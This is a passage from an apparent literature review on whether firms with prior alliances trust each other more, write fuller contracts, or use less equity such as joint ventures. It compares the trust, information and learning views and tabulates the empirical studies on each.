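Large American airlines often pay regional carriers to fly some routes for them, and they depend on informal cooperation when bad weather forces them to swap landing slots. Gil and colleagues, also in the review, found that after the 2008 financial crisis the large airlines were more likely to stop outsourcing a route when their whole relationship with the regional partner was worth less. A drop in the value of future business could explain this even if the airlines' opinion of their partners' character had not changed.

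These studies support the mechanism, but they come from settings where it should work best, because a buyer can easily tell whether the coffee arrived. Firm A may not know for years whether B copied its coating process.

### When a relationship calls for more ownership

The $6 million stake in the example works as a deposit, but ownership can also change what a partner gains by breaking a promise. In Baker and colleagues' model, a buyer promises a supplier a bonus for high quality. If the buyer owns the equipment, it also owns the goods and can keep them without paying the bonus. If the supplier owns the equipment, the buyer must at least pay what the goods would fetch elsewhere. But then the supplier has a reason to spend effort making the goods attractive to other customers so that it can bargain for more. Ownership may make the promise easier or harder to keep, depending on which problem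 is worse.

*Relational Contracts in Strategic Alliances* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002), a later draft by the same economists, applies this reasoning to alliances and reaches a result opposite to Gulati's. Its predictions depend on how much a joint project helps or harms each partner's main business. If these side effects are small, it predicts that firms dealing with each other once will use a contract, while firms with a continuing relationship will use a joint venture. If the effects are large, it predicts that the one-off pair will use a joint venture, while the continuing pair will sell the project to a separate company that neither controls. So a theory based purely on calculation does not always predict less equity between old partners, and a study that found more equity would not refute it.

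### The trust side's reply

Defenders of trust can point out that people often act fairly when nobody would catch them. Granovetter's traveller tips in a restaurant he will never visit again. In laboratory games where one player divides money with an anonymous stranger who can't respond, many players give some away. Sharing a few dollars is a poor guide to what a company would do with a secret worth $100 million, but the objection does weaken the second example, because if B cheated whenever the chance of detection fell below 94 percent, firms could hardly do research together under contract.

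The first example holds up better because it assumes that 60 percent of partners never cheat, without explaining why they are honest. Some may be loyal, and others may dislike lying. So A can do without trust in any rich sense, but only because there are trustworthy firms for A to find. Williamson had already accepted this point when he wrote that most people are decent.

The trust side also argues that a firm which treats its partner with suspicion may create the hostility it fears. Some of Macaulay's businessmen disliked careful contracts for much this reason. The worked examples leave this effect out. Suppose that B, offended by A's demand for a joint venture, kept back ideas worth $5 million to A. Equity would then cost A $20 million in all, and even with a stranger it would be no better than a contract. Williamson could add this cost to his calculation, but A would have to guess how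 B would feel, which a friend of B's would be more likely to know.

A related worry is that calculation becomes a habit. Richard Craswell, in a reply to Williamson that Cohen quotes, warned that people who calculate in most areas of life may be unable to stop when they want to sustain a loving relationship. Cohen sees the same danger in business, where managers who believe that commerce leaves room only for calculation may lose the ability to build any other kind of relationship. Neither offers evidence that this happens.

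Cohen's main argument is that Williamson confused trust with the reasons for it. He defines trusting a partner as relying on its commitment, without using contracts, penalties or monitoring to make it perform. Firm A may decide to trust firm B for calculated reasons, such as B's delivery record, and the trust is still real. If A gives up its protection only because B stands to make a large profit, A is relying on B's profit motive rather than its commitment. If A also counts on B's promise, A trusts B, and B betrays A by breaking it.

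This seems right as an account of the word "trust", but it does not much help a researcher with a database of alliances, because Cohen accepts that a bet and an act of trust look the same to an outsider. He suggests interviewing firms about why they gave up protection.

### Where the two views differ

Much of the dispute is about terms. If A relies on B because B has behaved well, one side calls this trust and the other calls it a good estimate, but both expect A to sign a contract. The views also differ in substance on whether working together changes B's conduct or only A's knowledge of it. On the trust view, B should treat A better than it treats a new partner, even if the stakes and the chance of getting caught are the same, whereas in the first example B treats everyone alike.

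Firm D has had ten clean alliances with other firms. By the arithmetic of the first example, the chance that D is an opportunist is less than one in a thousand. On the information view, A should therefore sign a contract with D more readily than with B, whereas on the trust view it should prefer B. In practice, A may prefer B simply because it may have no way of checking D's record.

The last alliance between two firms is a less clear test than it first appeared, because a calculating A may be relying on B's record and not on B's fear of losing business. If so, A should still accept a contract, since a reliable firm stays reliable to the end. Old partners that use contracts in their final alliance are therefore evidence against the view that A relies on B's fear of losing business, but not against the view that A relies on B's record.

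A sudden rise in temptation makes it easier to tell goodwill from fear of losing business. Suppose a rival offers B $40 million for the coating process, and selling it would cost B $32 million in future business. A selfish B would sell. If B feels some goodwill towards A, it may refuse the offer and may even tell A about it.

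## The learning view: repeated partners write fuller contracts and reuse the same form

In the worked example for the information view, A's first alliance with B taught it only how likely B was to cheat. Partners also learn many other things. Suppose that during the battery safety tests, B's engineers sent their results in a file format that A's software misread, and the two teams lost three weeks before anyone noticed. Neither firm had cheated or changed its view of the other's honesty, but their lawyers will specify the file format in the contract for the coating project.

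According to the learning view, prior ties matter mainly because partners learn from working together. Repeated partners write fuller contracts because they know what tends to go wrong between them and can easily describe it.

In the learning view, a contract is partly a manual for working together. Ariño and Reuer note that alliance contracts include some terms no court would enforce, such as business plans. A firm that feared only cheating would have little reason to negotiate these terms, but they make sense if the partners want to plan the work and find out early where they disagree.

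### Eleven contracts between two firms

Mayer and Argyres (2004), in *Learning to Contract*, followed two firms in the personal computer industry through 11 contracts they signed with each other between 1989 and 1997. The structure of the contracts changed many times. The value of the assets at risk in each project could not fully explain these changes, as it should if firms wrote contracts only to protect what they had at stake. Mayer and Argyres attributed most of the changes to the two firms learning how to work together and how to write contracts with each other.

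The firms learned from problems they had not expected. Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer (2007) retell part of this history in *Complementarity and Evolution of Contractual Provisions*. When the partners ran into communication problems, they tried different communication clauses until they found a set that worked. They experimented in the same way with descriptions of the work and with contingency plans for events that might upset a project. Mayer and Argyres call the learning incremental, local and not very far-sighted. In the standard economic account, by contrast, a firm surveys the hazards of an alliance and picks its safeguards in advance.

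The managers they interviewed said that more detailed contracts had increased trust between the firms. Once each side had spelled out what it expected of the other in various circumstances, they found it easier to rely on their partner. Some of Macaulay's businessmen had felt that careful contracts reduced trust. Both groups may be right, because they may have had different clauses in mind. A penalty clause implies distrust in a way that a clause on how to change a schedule does not.

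One pair of firms can show that this kind of learning happens, but not how common it is. This pair is also unlikely to be typical, because firms that learned nothing, or learned that they could not get along, would probably not have kept working together for nine years and signed 11 contracts.

### A supplier and its customers

Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer looked for the same learning across many pairs. A supplier of computer services, which they call Compustar, gave them access to all its contracts from 1986 to 1998. They sampled about a quarter of these by the first letter of the customer's name and ended up with 386. A typical contract was five pages long and covered a single project, and half of the projects lasted seven weeks or less. Two Compustar engineers read the contracts, rated the detail of each task description on a seven-point scale, and noted whether each contract planned for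 contingencies, which 41 percent did not. One contingency clause barred either side from changing the scope, price or timetable until both had approved the change in writing.

The researchers measured shared history as the number of weeks Compustar had already worked with the customer's business unit. The longer the two had worked together, the more likely their contract was to plan for contingencies, even after the researchers allowed for the project's size, how much innovation it needed and several other features. The trust view predicts that such planning would become less likely. The estimates imply that if a contract with a new customer had a 50 percent chance of including such clauses, a similar contract after a year of working together would have a 62 to 66 percent chance.

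Argyres and colleagues also expected longer relationships to bring more detailed task descriptions, but found no significant effect. Across all customers, task descriptions became less detailed over the years. They suggest that Compustar may have gained a reputation for honest dealing, so that buyers asked for less in writing, or may have learned which details were useless. The first explanation belongs to the information view.

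Planning for contingencies may show firms which tasks they have described too vaguely, and describing tasks carefully may show them what could go wrong. If so, planning for contingencies in one contract should lead to better task descriptions in the next one with the same customer, and vice versa. Argyres and colleagues report both effects, but they used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. Neither effect would be significant at the usual 5 percent level on the more common two-tailed test. The effect of a longer relationship on contingency planning would easily pass either test.

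Compustar's customers bought services from it and did not pool research with it, and only about 15 percent of the projects needed Compustar's proprietary technology, so neither side had much to steal. The study is good evidence of how contracts develop when firms worry mainly about misunderstandings, but it covers only part of the problem for A, which also has a secret to protect.

### Who learns, and what they learn

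A shared past may add detail to contracts through learning and remove it through trust, but researchers see only the net result. Vanneste and Puranam (2010), in *Repeated Interactions and Contractual Detail*, therefore looked for places where learning should be strongest. They used a survey of information technology purchases by 788 small and medium-sized Dutch firms, and separated the technical detail in the contracts from the legal detail. The learning effect was stronger for technical detail, and stronger in firms with information technology expertise than in firms without it.

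One would expect both results if firms learn from experience how to specify what they want. A buyer with some expertise learns from its first purchase that the software must handle a certain number of users at once. It learns much less about which court should hear a dispute. The trust view does not easily explain either result, because a firm that understands computers has no obvious reason to trust its supplier any less.

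The Dutch result differs from Compustar's, where task descriptions stayed about equally detailed even as relationships grew longer. This may be because most of Compustar's customers were large Fortune 500 companies, which probably knew how to describe a computing project before hiring Compustar, while a small Dutch firm may have been buying its first serious system.

Both studies concern buyers and suppliers. Ryall and Sampson, whose repeated partners also wrote more detailed contracts, studied technology alliances. They took the contracts from filings that American stock market rules require of listed companies, for the years 1991 to 2000. They counted how many of six kinds of detail each contract contained:

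- technical specifications
- deadlines for each stage
- the number of employees that each side would contribute
- the names of particular people
- the technologies that each firm would bring
- who would own which results

When the researchers first read a few contracts closely, strangers seemed to write the more specific ones. They suspected that this was because the projects differed. A firm may be willing to start a broad, open-ended project only with a partner it knows, and nobody can set deadlines for a project like that. After they controlled for the breadth of the technology, the length of the alliance and other factors, the repeated partners' contracts were more detailed. Simply comparing the two groups might have led a researcher to conclude that familiar partners need less in writing.

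Ryall and Sampson also found that firms wrote more detailed contracts if they had often formed alliances, whoever the partners were. The firms in the sample had formed 25 alliances on average in the previous five years. The finding supports the learning view, since A's alliances with other companies can't make it trust B. But it also makes A and B's shared history seem less important, because if A's lawyers get better at writing alliance contracts, A should write a good one with a stranger too.

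### Fewer progress reports, the same termination clauses

Researchers who study the content of contracts usually distinguish enforcement provisions from coordination provisions. Enforcement provisions deter or punish breach, for example by letting a firm end the alliance if its partner misuses confidential information. Coordination provisions specify who does what, when, and how the partners keep each other informed. If an earlier alliance makes a firm less afraid that its partner will cheat, the firm should need fewer enforcement provisions, but it's not obvious why its need for coordination provisions would change.

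Reuer and Ariño (2007), in *Strategic alliance contracts*, found almost the reverse. Firms that had worked together before were less likely to include provisions for exchanging information and coordinating the alliance, but no less likely to negotiate enforcement provisions.

This is hard to explain on the trust view, because the clauses that trust should make unnecessary were the ones that stayed. The result fits a version of the learning view better. Two firms that work together repeatedly develop stable patterns of interaction, which *Interorganizational Routines and Performance in Strategic Alliances* (Zollo, Reuer and Singh, 2002) calls interorganizational routines. If A's and B's engineers already speak every Monday, the contract doesn't need to tell them to. Leaving out that instruction doesn't require A to trust B's honesty, so A keeps its right to terminate.

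This evidence comes from a small survey, though. *Contractual Complexity in Strategic Alliances* (Reuer and Ariño, 2005), an earlier version of the work, describes how it was done. Reuer and Ariño identified 436 alliances that Spanish firms had formed between 1986 and 1992, sent out 189 questionnaires and received usable answers about 88 alliances. Ariño and Reuer's figures on audit rights come from the same survey. The contracts contained 3.7 of the eight provisions on average, with arbitration clauses in 55 percent and termination clauses in 53 percent. With 88 alliances, a study can easily miss a modest difference, so "no less likely" means only that Reuer and Ariño did not detect one. Some enforcement provisions may also stay in for reasons that have little to do with the partner, for example because a lawyer puts an arbitration clause in every contract.

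Reuer and Ariño's labels for the provisions are also open to question. They grouped the eight provisions by which ones tended to appear in the same contracts. One group covers confidentiality, termination and the settling of disputes by outsiders. The other covers written reports, prompt notice when a partner departs from the agreement, and the right to audit the partner's records. In the journal article, they describe this second group as informational and as helping to coordinate the alliance. But in the first version, *Contractual heterogeneity in strategic alliances* (2002), they wrote that prior partners used fewer provisions for "monitoring and control". An audit right is at least as useful for catching cheating as for coordinating work. If prior partners mainly gave up the right to audit each other, both the trust view and the information view would predict the result.

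The kind of trust that grew may also matter. If A has become sure of B's skill but no surer of its honesty, it has competence trust without goodwill trust. A would then stop asking for progress reports but keep the termination clause, the pattern Reuer and Ariño found.

### Do trust and contracts replace each other?

Two safeguards are substitutes if having one reduces the need for the other, and complements if each makes the other work better. Most of the debate about contract detail is about which of these describes trust and contracts. It seems that contracts should become less detailed as trust grows if the two are substitutes, and more detailed if they are complements.

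This inference is less certain than it seems because, as Ryall and Sampson point out, a shared past reduces both the benefit of a contract clause and the cost of writing it. Suppose a clause would prevent a dispute that would cost A $1 million. With a stranger, the dispute has a 4 percent chance of happening, so the clause is worth $40,000. Negotiating it would cost $50,000, so A leaves it out. After the safety tests, the chance of the dispute has fallen to 2 percent and the clause is worth only $20,000. But the two legal teams now know each other's habits and can agree on it for $10,000, so A includes it.

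Good relations have halved the value of the clause, so trust and the contract are substitutes here, yet the old partners still write the longer contract. With slightly different costs, such as $30,000 to negotiate the clause with a stranger and $25,000 with B, A would include it only in the stranger's contract. Counting clauses therefore can't show whether trust and contracts are substitutes, because the number also depends on how the cost of writing them has changed.

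The best-known study supporting the complements view is by Poppo and Zenger, published in 2002. Ryall and Sampson report that it examined outsourcing and found that firms customised their contracts more as their relationships deepened. According to Ariño and Reuer, the measure was a single question in which managers rated how far "the formal contract is highly customized and required considerable work". The question combines customisation with work, but the learning view predicts that experienced partners write more customised contracts with less work. A manager who agreed strongly might have meant either.

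On the other side, Weber (2017), in *A Sociocognitive View of Repeated Interfirm Exchanges*, cites a 2004 study by Corts and Singh as the standard example of substitutes. Duplat, Klijn and colleagues (2020), in *Renegotiation of joint venture contracts*, say that the literature's predictions and results vary widely, and refer readers to a 2015 review by Cao and Lumineau.

Weber argues that the answer depends on what managers learn from an alliance, which in turn depends on how the contract is worded. Her paper proposes this theory but does not test it. The same term can sound like a threat or an opportunity. For example, a contract can say that a firm may terminate early, or it can run for a shorter period and say that the firms may extend it. Under the first kind, which she calls a prevention contract, managers watch for failures. They also tend to attribute an outsider's good behaviour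 to circumstances and its bad behaviour to its character. So if B behaves well under a contract full of penalties, A's managers may credit the penalties and, despite the successful alliance, think no better of B's honesty.

If Weber is right, the number of earlier alliances is a poor measure of trust, because some of those alliances will have built hardly any. Similarly, in the information view, A learns nothing about B's honesty from an alliance in which B had no chance to cheat. Weber's argument goes further, because A's managers can fail to learn even when B did have the chance.

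She also reports an objection that Ryall and Sampson raised in a later article (2009). Partners may learn that a clause was useless and remove it, and Ryall and Sampson conceded that no theory yet predicts when firms will add clauses and when they will remove them. This is a serious weakness in the learning view, because its defenders can explain longer contracts between old partners as learning what to add, and shorter ones as learning what to leave out. They need predictions that could turn out wrong. Vanneste and Puranam's work is valuable because its prediction could have failed if firms without expertise had learned just as much as the others.

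Another objection is that the contract a firm expects to need may affect its choice of partner. *When do firms enter a repeated partnership?*, a study of 555 high-technology alliances formed between 2001 and 2009, concludes that a firm's choice between an old partner and a new one depends partly on the contract terms. A firm that knows a complicated project will need a long contract might return to an old partner because the negotiation will be easier. Old partners would then have longer contracts even if they had learned nothing about writing contracts.

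### After the partners have signed

Most of these studies examine the contract as first signed, but Duplat and colleagues looked at what joint venture partners did afterwards. Partners can fill gaps in their contract later, but renegotiating takes time and legal work, and a partner may see a request for new safeguards as a sign of suspicion.

Using survey data on joint ventures, Duplat and colleagues found that incomplete contracts led to less renegotiation when the partners had prior ties and more when the venture had an active board. They argue that repeat partners can work around a gap before it does damage, whereas a board gives partners a place to repair the contract once the damage appears.

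After signing, a shared past seems to replace some contract writing. Duplat and colleagues call this relational governance, a term that covers both trust and practice, and their result can't separate the two. A and B might leave a gap in the contract unfilled because neither expects the other to exploit it, or because their engineers dealt with the same problem during the safety tests and know what to do. Duplat and colleagues also counted only additions to the contract, so they can't say whether old partners removed clauses.

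They found that an active board led the partners in these ventures to add to their contracts. Economists had often described a joint venture's board as filling the gaps in the contract, which suggests that a firm with a good board needs a less detailed one. If the same is true elsewhere, firms that choose equity can rely on simpler contracts only for a while.

### Using the same form again

On the learning view, partners also learn how to run a particular kind of alliance, and much of what they learn doesn't help them run other kinds. García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Sánchez-Lorda (2014) therefore argue in *Contractual form in repeated alliances with the same partner* that firms tend to repeat the form they used before. They give the reasoning and the tests in more detail in their Spanish-language paper, *Relaciones previas y forma contractual de las alianzas tecnológicas*.

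Partners in a joint venture deal with each other through a board and a management hierarchy, so they learn how to prepare a board meeting, which decisions to bring to it and how to read the venture's accounts. In a contractual alliance, they work through liaison staff and make decisions less formally, so they learn which people to call. Partners who switched from one form to the other would have to learn new routines. It's easier to stay with the form they know, even if another would suit the new project slightly better.

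García Canal and colleagues used a commercial database of alliances compiled from news reports. Their sample was more than 2,000 two-partner technology alliances that began between 1992 and 1999 and included at least one firm from the 15 countries of the European Union at the time. For each alliance, they searched the database back to 1982 for earlier alliances between the same two firms.

The researchers first treated all earlier alliances alike, as Gulati had done, and found no significant effect on whether the partners set up a joint venture. Then they separated the earlier alliances by form. Partners that had set up a joint venture before were more likely to set up another, and partners that had used a contract before were less likely to set up a joint venture. These effects had cancelled each other out in the first analysis. The effect of past joint ventures was more robust, and remained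 when the researchers counted earlier alliances instead of recording whether there had been any. The number of past contracts made no significant difference. They suggest that one contract may be enough to set up the procedures that a pair will use for later projects.

Their result could explain why other studies disagree about equity. Suppose, with invented figures, that in every sample strangers set up a joint venture in 30 percent of their alliances, pairs that have had a joint venture do so in 50 percent, and pairs that have had only a contract do so in 20 percent. The overall rate for repeated partners then depends on how many of them have had a joint venture. If a third have, the rate is 30 percent, the same as for strangers. If only a tenth have, it falls to 23 percent, and a researcher will find, as Gulati did, that repeated partners use less equity. If 60 percent have, it rises to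 38 percent, and the researcher will find that they use more.

Gulati's result might therefore have come from a sample in which most earlier alliances were contracts. Checking this would require splitting the earlier alliances in his data by form. If pairs that began with a joint venture were no less likely than strangers to use one in later alliances, that would be hard to reconcile with the trust view.

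Repetition does not prove that routines are the reason, because two firms that chose a joint venture once may face the same hazards the second time. If B is a direct rival in a country with weak patents, A should want ownership in every project with B, whether or not they have developed routines. García Canal and colleagues tried to account for this by adding a separate term to their model for each pair of firms that appeared in the sample more than once, which absorbs whatever stays constant about the pair. But a pair with one alliance in the 1980s and one in the 1990s appears in the sample only once and gets no such term, so its choices could still reflect a constant hazard. Their results on hazards were mixed. Weak patent protection led to more joint ventures, as economists would expect, but direct competition between the partners led to fewer, and so did joint research, the opposite of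 what Gulati found.

Partners may also reuse a form out of inertia. A lawyer with last year's contract on file may start from it because it's there. The partners would then repeat the form without having learned anything from it, and they would be hard to tell apart from partners that had learned.

The learning view does not address whether the old form is safe enough for the new project. A and B ran their safety tests under a contract, when there was little worth stealing. If they sign a similar contract for the coating project because they know how to work with it, they will save on lawyers and meetings, and their engineers will exchange files in the right format from the first day. But what they learned about file formats will not stop B from copying a process worth $100 million.

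## Do repeated partners use less equity? The studies compared

All three views are meant to explain Gulati's finding that repeated partners use less equity. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in other countries, industries and decades, and most have not found it.

Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal compared the studies that had appeared by 2015. By their account, Santoro and McGill (2005) and Filson and Morales (2006) agreed with Gulati (1995) and Gulati and Singh (1998) that repeated partners use less equity. García-Canal (1996), Oxley (1999), Oxley and Sampson (2004), Sampson (2004), Globerman and Nielsen (2007), Nigro and colleagues (2012) and Phene and Tallman (2012) found no clear effect. Reuer and Ariño (2002), Colombo (2003) and Kuittinen and colleagues (2009) found that repeated partners use more equity. Casciaro (2003) and Pateli and Lioukas (2011) are harder to classify.

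García-Canal, Valdés-Llaneza and Sánchez-Lorda (2008), in *Technological flows and choice of joint ventures in technology alliances*, found no clear effect of prior alliances on the use of equity among European firms and their partners. Frankort, Friedmann and Kavusan (2026), in *Managing alliance portfolio interdependencies for innovation*, found none among American biotechnology firms. *When do firms enter a repeated partnership?*, the 2017 study of 555 high-technology alliances, found that repeated partners shared equity less often.

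In the table, "no clear effect" means that chance could easily account for any difference between repeated partners and strangers.

| Study | Alliances | Industry | Form measured | Equity between repeated partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulati, 1995 | 2,400 of American, European and Japanese firms, 1970–1989 | Biopharmaceuticals, new materials, cars | Joint venture | Less |
| Gulati and Singh, 1998 | The same 2,400 | The same | Joint venture | Less |
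| Santoro and McGill, 2005 | 642 from 2000 | Biotechnology, pharmaceuticals | Ranked scale of forms | Less |
| Filson and Morales, 2006 | 4,344 from the mid-1970s to June 2001 | Biotechnology | Any equity link | Less |
| *When do firms enter a repeated partnership?*, 2017 | 555 from 2001–2009 | High technology | Equity sharing | Less |
| García-Canal, 1996 | 663 with a Spanish partner | Not stated | Joint venture | No clear effect |
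| Oxley, 1999 | 727 between an American and a foreign firm | Biotechnology, information technology, new materials | Joint venture | No clear effect |
| Oxley and Sampson, 2004 | 208 international research alliances | Electronics, telecommunications equipment | Joint venture | No clear effect |
| Sampson, 2004 | 232 research alliances | Telecommunications equipment | Joint venture | No clear effect |
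| Globerman and Nielsen, 2007 | 120 with a Danish partner | Not stated | Joint venture | No clear effect |
| García-Canal and colleagues, 2008 | 2,262 technology alliances with an EU partner, 1992–1999 | Various | Joint venture | No clear effect |
| Nigro and colleagues, 2012 | Number not stated | Biopharmaceuticals | Form of alliance | No clear effect |
| Phene and Tallman, 2012 | 2,552 from 1990–2009 | Biotechnology | Joint venture | No clear effect |
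| Frankort and colleagues, 2026 | 609 research alliances, 1996–2000 | Biotechnology | Joint venture | No clear effect |
| Reuer and Ariño, 2002 | 71 with a Spanish partner, 1986–1992 | Not stated | Joint venture | More |
| Colombo, 2003 | 271 among 67 of the world's largest firms in the industry, 1983–1986 | Information technology | Joint venture | More |
| Kuittinen and colleagues, 2009 | 1,918 of 12 European and North American companies | Information and communications technology | Joint venture | More |
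| Casciaro, 2003 | 719 in the United States | Telecommunications, entertainment, computers | Joint venture | Disputed |
| Pateli and Lioukas, 2011 | 122 with a Greek partner | Telecommunications, information technology, internet, new media | Any equity | More, but only in innovation alliances |

### Counting the findings

Some of these studies overlap. Gulati's two papers count as one finding because they describe the same alliances. Sampson's 232 alliances probably overlap with those she studied with Oxley, since both papers cover research by telecommunications equipment makers. Santoro and McGill's alliances date from 2000, within the period that Filson and Morales covered in much the same industry. García-Canal's team also wrote the later paper that sorted earlier alliances by form. That paper found no overall effect, but it has no row of its own because it covers much the same alliances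 as the 2008 paper.

After allowing for these overlaps, at most four separate samples show less equity between repeated partners, about eight show no clear effect and three show more. Gulati's result is not peculiar to his data, because the 555 alliances from a later period point the same way. But it isn't a general rule, so if we knew only that A and B had worked together before, we couldn't say whether this made a joint venture less likely.

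Casciaro's study is hard to classify. In their 2015 review, Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal record no significant effect in the table but list Casciaro in the text among the researchers who found more equity. In their 2008 paper with Sánchez-Lorda, they put the study with those that found less, adding that it gave "only partial evidence". A paper that tests several versions of its model might give some support to each reading, but it can't count firmly for any of them.

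Pateli and Lioukas found no clear effect across their 122 alliances, but they found more equity between repeated partners in the alliances aimed at innovation. A subgroup result like this can arise by chance. If a researcher tests five separate groups and there is no real effect in any of them, the chance that at least one will pass the usual 5 percent test is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Still, innovation alliances are an obvious group to examine, so the result may be real. If so, the trust view has trouble explaining it, because partners in innovation alliances have the most to steal from each other, and trust should reduce their need for equity the most.

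### When "no clear effect" means too few alliances

A study can miss a large effect if it has too few alliances. Suppose that strangers set up a joint venture in 40 percent of their alliances and old partners in 25 percent. A researcher collects 120 alliances, as many as Globerman and Nielsen had, and 36 of them are between old partners. The measured gap would have to be about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the researcher would miss the true 15-point gap about six times in ten. With 2,400 alliances in the same proportions, the researcher would almost never miss it.

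Sample size doesn't fully explain why the results differ, though. Phene and Tallman studied more alliances than Gulati and found no clear effect. García-Canal and colleagues studied nearly as many, and their estimate is precise. For a pair of firms with a one-in-three chance of setting up a joint venture, it implies that one more earlier alliance would put that chance between 32 and 36 percent. This is good evidence that the number of earlier alliances made little difference in their sample.

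Frankort and colleagues also report no clear effect, but joint ventures made up only 4 percent of their 683 observations, or fewer than 30. Some alliances count twice because both partners were in the sample. By the same calculation, one earlier alliance could change a pair's chance of choosing a joint venture from 4 percent to anywhere between about 2 and 14 percent. So they could have missed even a large effect, whereas García-Canal and colleagues could not have.

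A simple count of studies gives these two results equal weight. A meta-analysis, which combines estimates from many studies, would normally weight each one by its precision. If the two papers had measured exactly the same thing, the 2008 estimate would get more than 200 times the weight of the 2026 one. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal suggested a meta-analysis in 2015. Cao and Lumineau published one that year, but it covers a related question, how contracts and trust work together. Averaging the results would not settle the matter, because the studies measured different things.

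### What counts as equity

Most of these researchers separated joint ventures from all other alliances, but Santoro and McGill ranked alliances on a scale of forms, and Filson and Morales recorded any equity link. This difference in measures matters in biotechnology. Filson and Morales found less equity between repeated partners, while Phene and Tallman found no clear effect on joint ventures. The periods they studied overlap by more than ten years. Joint ventures are rare in this industry, so much of the equity that Filson and Morales recorded probably came from larger companies buying shares in small biotechnology firms.

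The early genomics deals that Robinson and Stuart examined suggest that a drug company may buy such shares mainly to finance research. By the second alliance, the small firm may have listed on a stock exchange and found money elsewhere. The second deal would then involve less new equity even if the drug company trusted the small firm no more than before.

Frankort and colleagues found another sign that firms treat minority stakes and joint ventures differently. In an extra analysis that put minority stakes in their own category, a firm's other alliances helped to explain whether it chose a plain contract or a joint venture, but not whether it added a stake to a contract. Firms seem to buy stakes for different reasons than they form joint ventures, so a study that groups both as "equity" may mix two different effects.

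Industry also seems to matter, though the pattern is loose. Gulati's sample included biopharmaceuticals, and the two later studies that the review lists as agreeing with him covered only biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. No study confined to information technology or telecommunications clearly found less equity, and two found more. But Kuittinen and colleagues' 1,918 alliances belong to only 12 companies, so the result could come entirely from two or three companies that preferred both joint ventures and familiar partners.

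### Joint ventures went out of fashion

In a study that covers many years, a general change in the use of joint ventures can look like an effect of prior alliances. García-Canal and colleagues cite a count by Hagedoorn in which the share of new research partnerships formed as joint ventures fell from 90 percent in 1970 to less than 10 percent in 1998. Repeated partnerships tend to become more common over the years a study covers, because firms have had longer to build a history with each other.

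In an invented example, a researcher has 100 alliances from 1975, of which 60 percent were joint ventures, and 100 from 1985, of which 30 percent were. In each year, old partners and strangers used joint ventures equally often, but only 5 of the 1975 alliances were between old partners, compared with 30 of the 1985 alliances. Across both years, old partners set up 12 joint ventures in 35 alliances (34 percent), and strangers set up 78 in 165 (47 percent). The researcher would find that old partners used less equity, although no firm had treated an old partner differently from a stranger.

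Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing alliances from the same year. Frankort and colleagues did so by adding a separate term for each year to their model. Santoro and McGill's alliances all date from 2000, so the trend can't explain their result. The trend could distort results from samples that cover decades, such as Gulati's and Filson and Morales's, if the researchers did not account for the year.

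The decline of joint ventures also weakens one explanation from the learning view, that partners tend to reuse the form they know. If most early research partnerships were joint ventures, many of the repeated partners in Gulati's data had probably shared one before. Reuse should then have led them to set up more joint ventures than strangers did, but he found that they set up fewer. This is not conclusive, because Hagedoorn's figures cover only research partnerships. Colombo's result is easier to explain by reuse, because his alliances date from 1983 to 1986 and many of the partners' earlier alliances may well have been joint ventures.

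### What the partners were working on

Repeated partners may choose different projects from strangers. García-Canal and colleagues sorted technology alliances by what the partners exchanged, and the use of joint ventures varied enormously:

| What the partners did | Share that set up a joint venture |
|---|---|
| Combined existing technologies without research | 71 percent |
| Did research without building on an existing technology of either partner | 37 percent |
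| Did research that combined both partners' technologies | 26 percent |
| Transferred one partner's technology without research | 19 percent |
| Did research that built on one partner's technology | 11 percent |

Their example of combining existing technologies is Eurokera, which Corning and Saint-Gobain formed to make glass-ceramic cooktops. Corning contributed the product technology and Saint-Gobain the process technology. When a cooktop sells, it is hard to tell how much of the profit came from each technology, so it is simpler for the partners to own the company together and share its profit. Applied Microbiology and SmithKline Beecham, by contrast, agreed to develop oral hygiene products from an antimicrobial agent that Applied Microbiology already had. Partners in such an alliance know whose technology they are starting from and can settle by contract who will own any new patents.

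Many earlier studies used a single category for joint research, which groups alliances that combine existing technologies with those that start research from nothing. García-Canal and colleagues showed that this can matter for repeated partners. Without controlling for the kind of exchange, they found that each earlier alliance seemed to make a joint venture slightly more likely, though the result was only borderline significant. With that control, the estimate fell by more than half and was no longer even borderline significant. Repeated partners were slightly more likely to combine existing technologies, and this may have produced much of the apparent effect.

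Sampson found that firms were most likely to choose a joint venture when their technical knowledge overlapped moderately. Firms that know almost the same things have little to learn or steal from each other, and firms with very different knowledge cannot easily use what leaks. With moderate overlap, each firm has knowledge worth copying and its partner understands enough to copy it.

An earlier alliance may change how much the partners have in common. Suppose B's engineers knew nothing about coatings when they first met A's. After three years of safety tests, they may know enough to copy A's process, which gives A a new reason to want a joint venture. If B had started with some knowledge of coatings, the same three years might have made the two firms' knowledge so similar that A had little left to protect. Sampson did not test whether earlier alliances have this effect. If they do, an earlier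 alliance could lead to more equity between some partners and less between others, regardless of its effect on trust.

### Who counts as a repeated partner

Studies also count earlier alliances differently. García-Canal and colleagues included every alliance between two firms since 1982, while Frankort and colleagues included only those from the previous five years. Using such a count in a model gives the fifth alliance the same weight as the first. If most of the change comes with the first alliance, when the firms stop being strangers, a few pairs with many alliances can hide it. In the 2008 sample, most pairs had no earlier alliances and a few had many, with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

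Gaps in the records also make some repeated partners look like strangers. The database that García-Canal and colleagues used is less thorough for alliances formed before 1988. Suppose true strangers set up joint ventures in 30 percent of cases and old partners in 20 percent. If a quarter of the "strangers" in the data were really old partners, the measured rate for strangers would be 27.5 percent, and the gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 7.5. Missing records usually make an effect look weaker than it is, so they may help to explain why some studies found no effect.

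### Choosing the partner and the form together

A firm may choose its partner and decide how to protect itself at the same time, based on the project it has in mind. Valdés-Llaneza and García-Canal cite research showing that firms prefer familiar partners when markets are uncertain, when the project needs a large technological commitment, or when they are attempting a radical innovation. Firms are also most likely to want a joint venture for these projects.

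This could hide the effect of trust completely. Suppose that trust really does reduce the use of joint ventures, as in these invented figures:

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers who set up a joint venture | 20 percent | 70 percent |
| Old partners who set up a joint venture | 10 percent | 50 percent |

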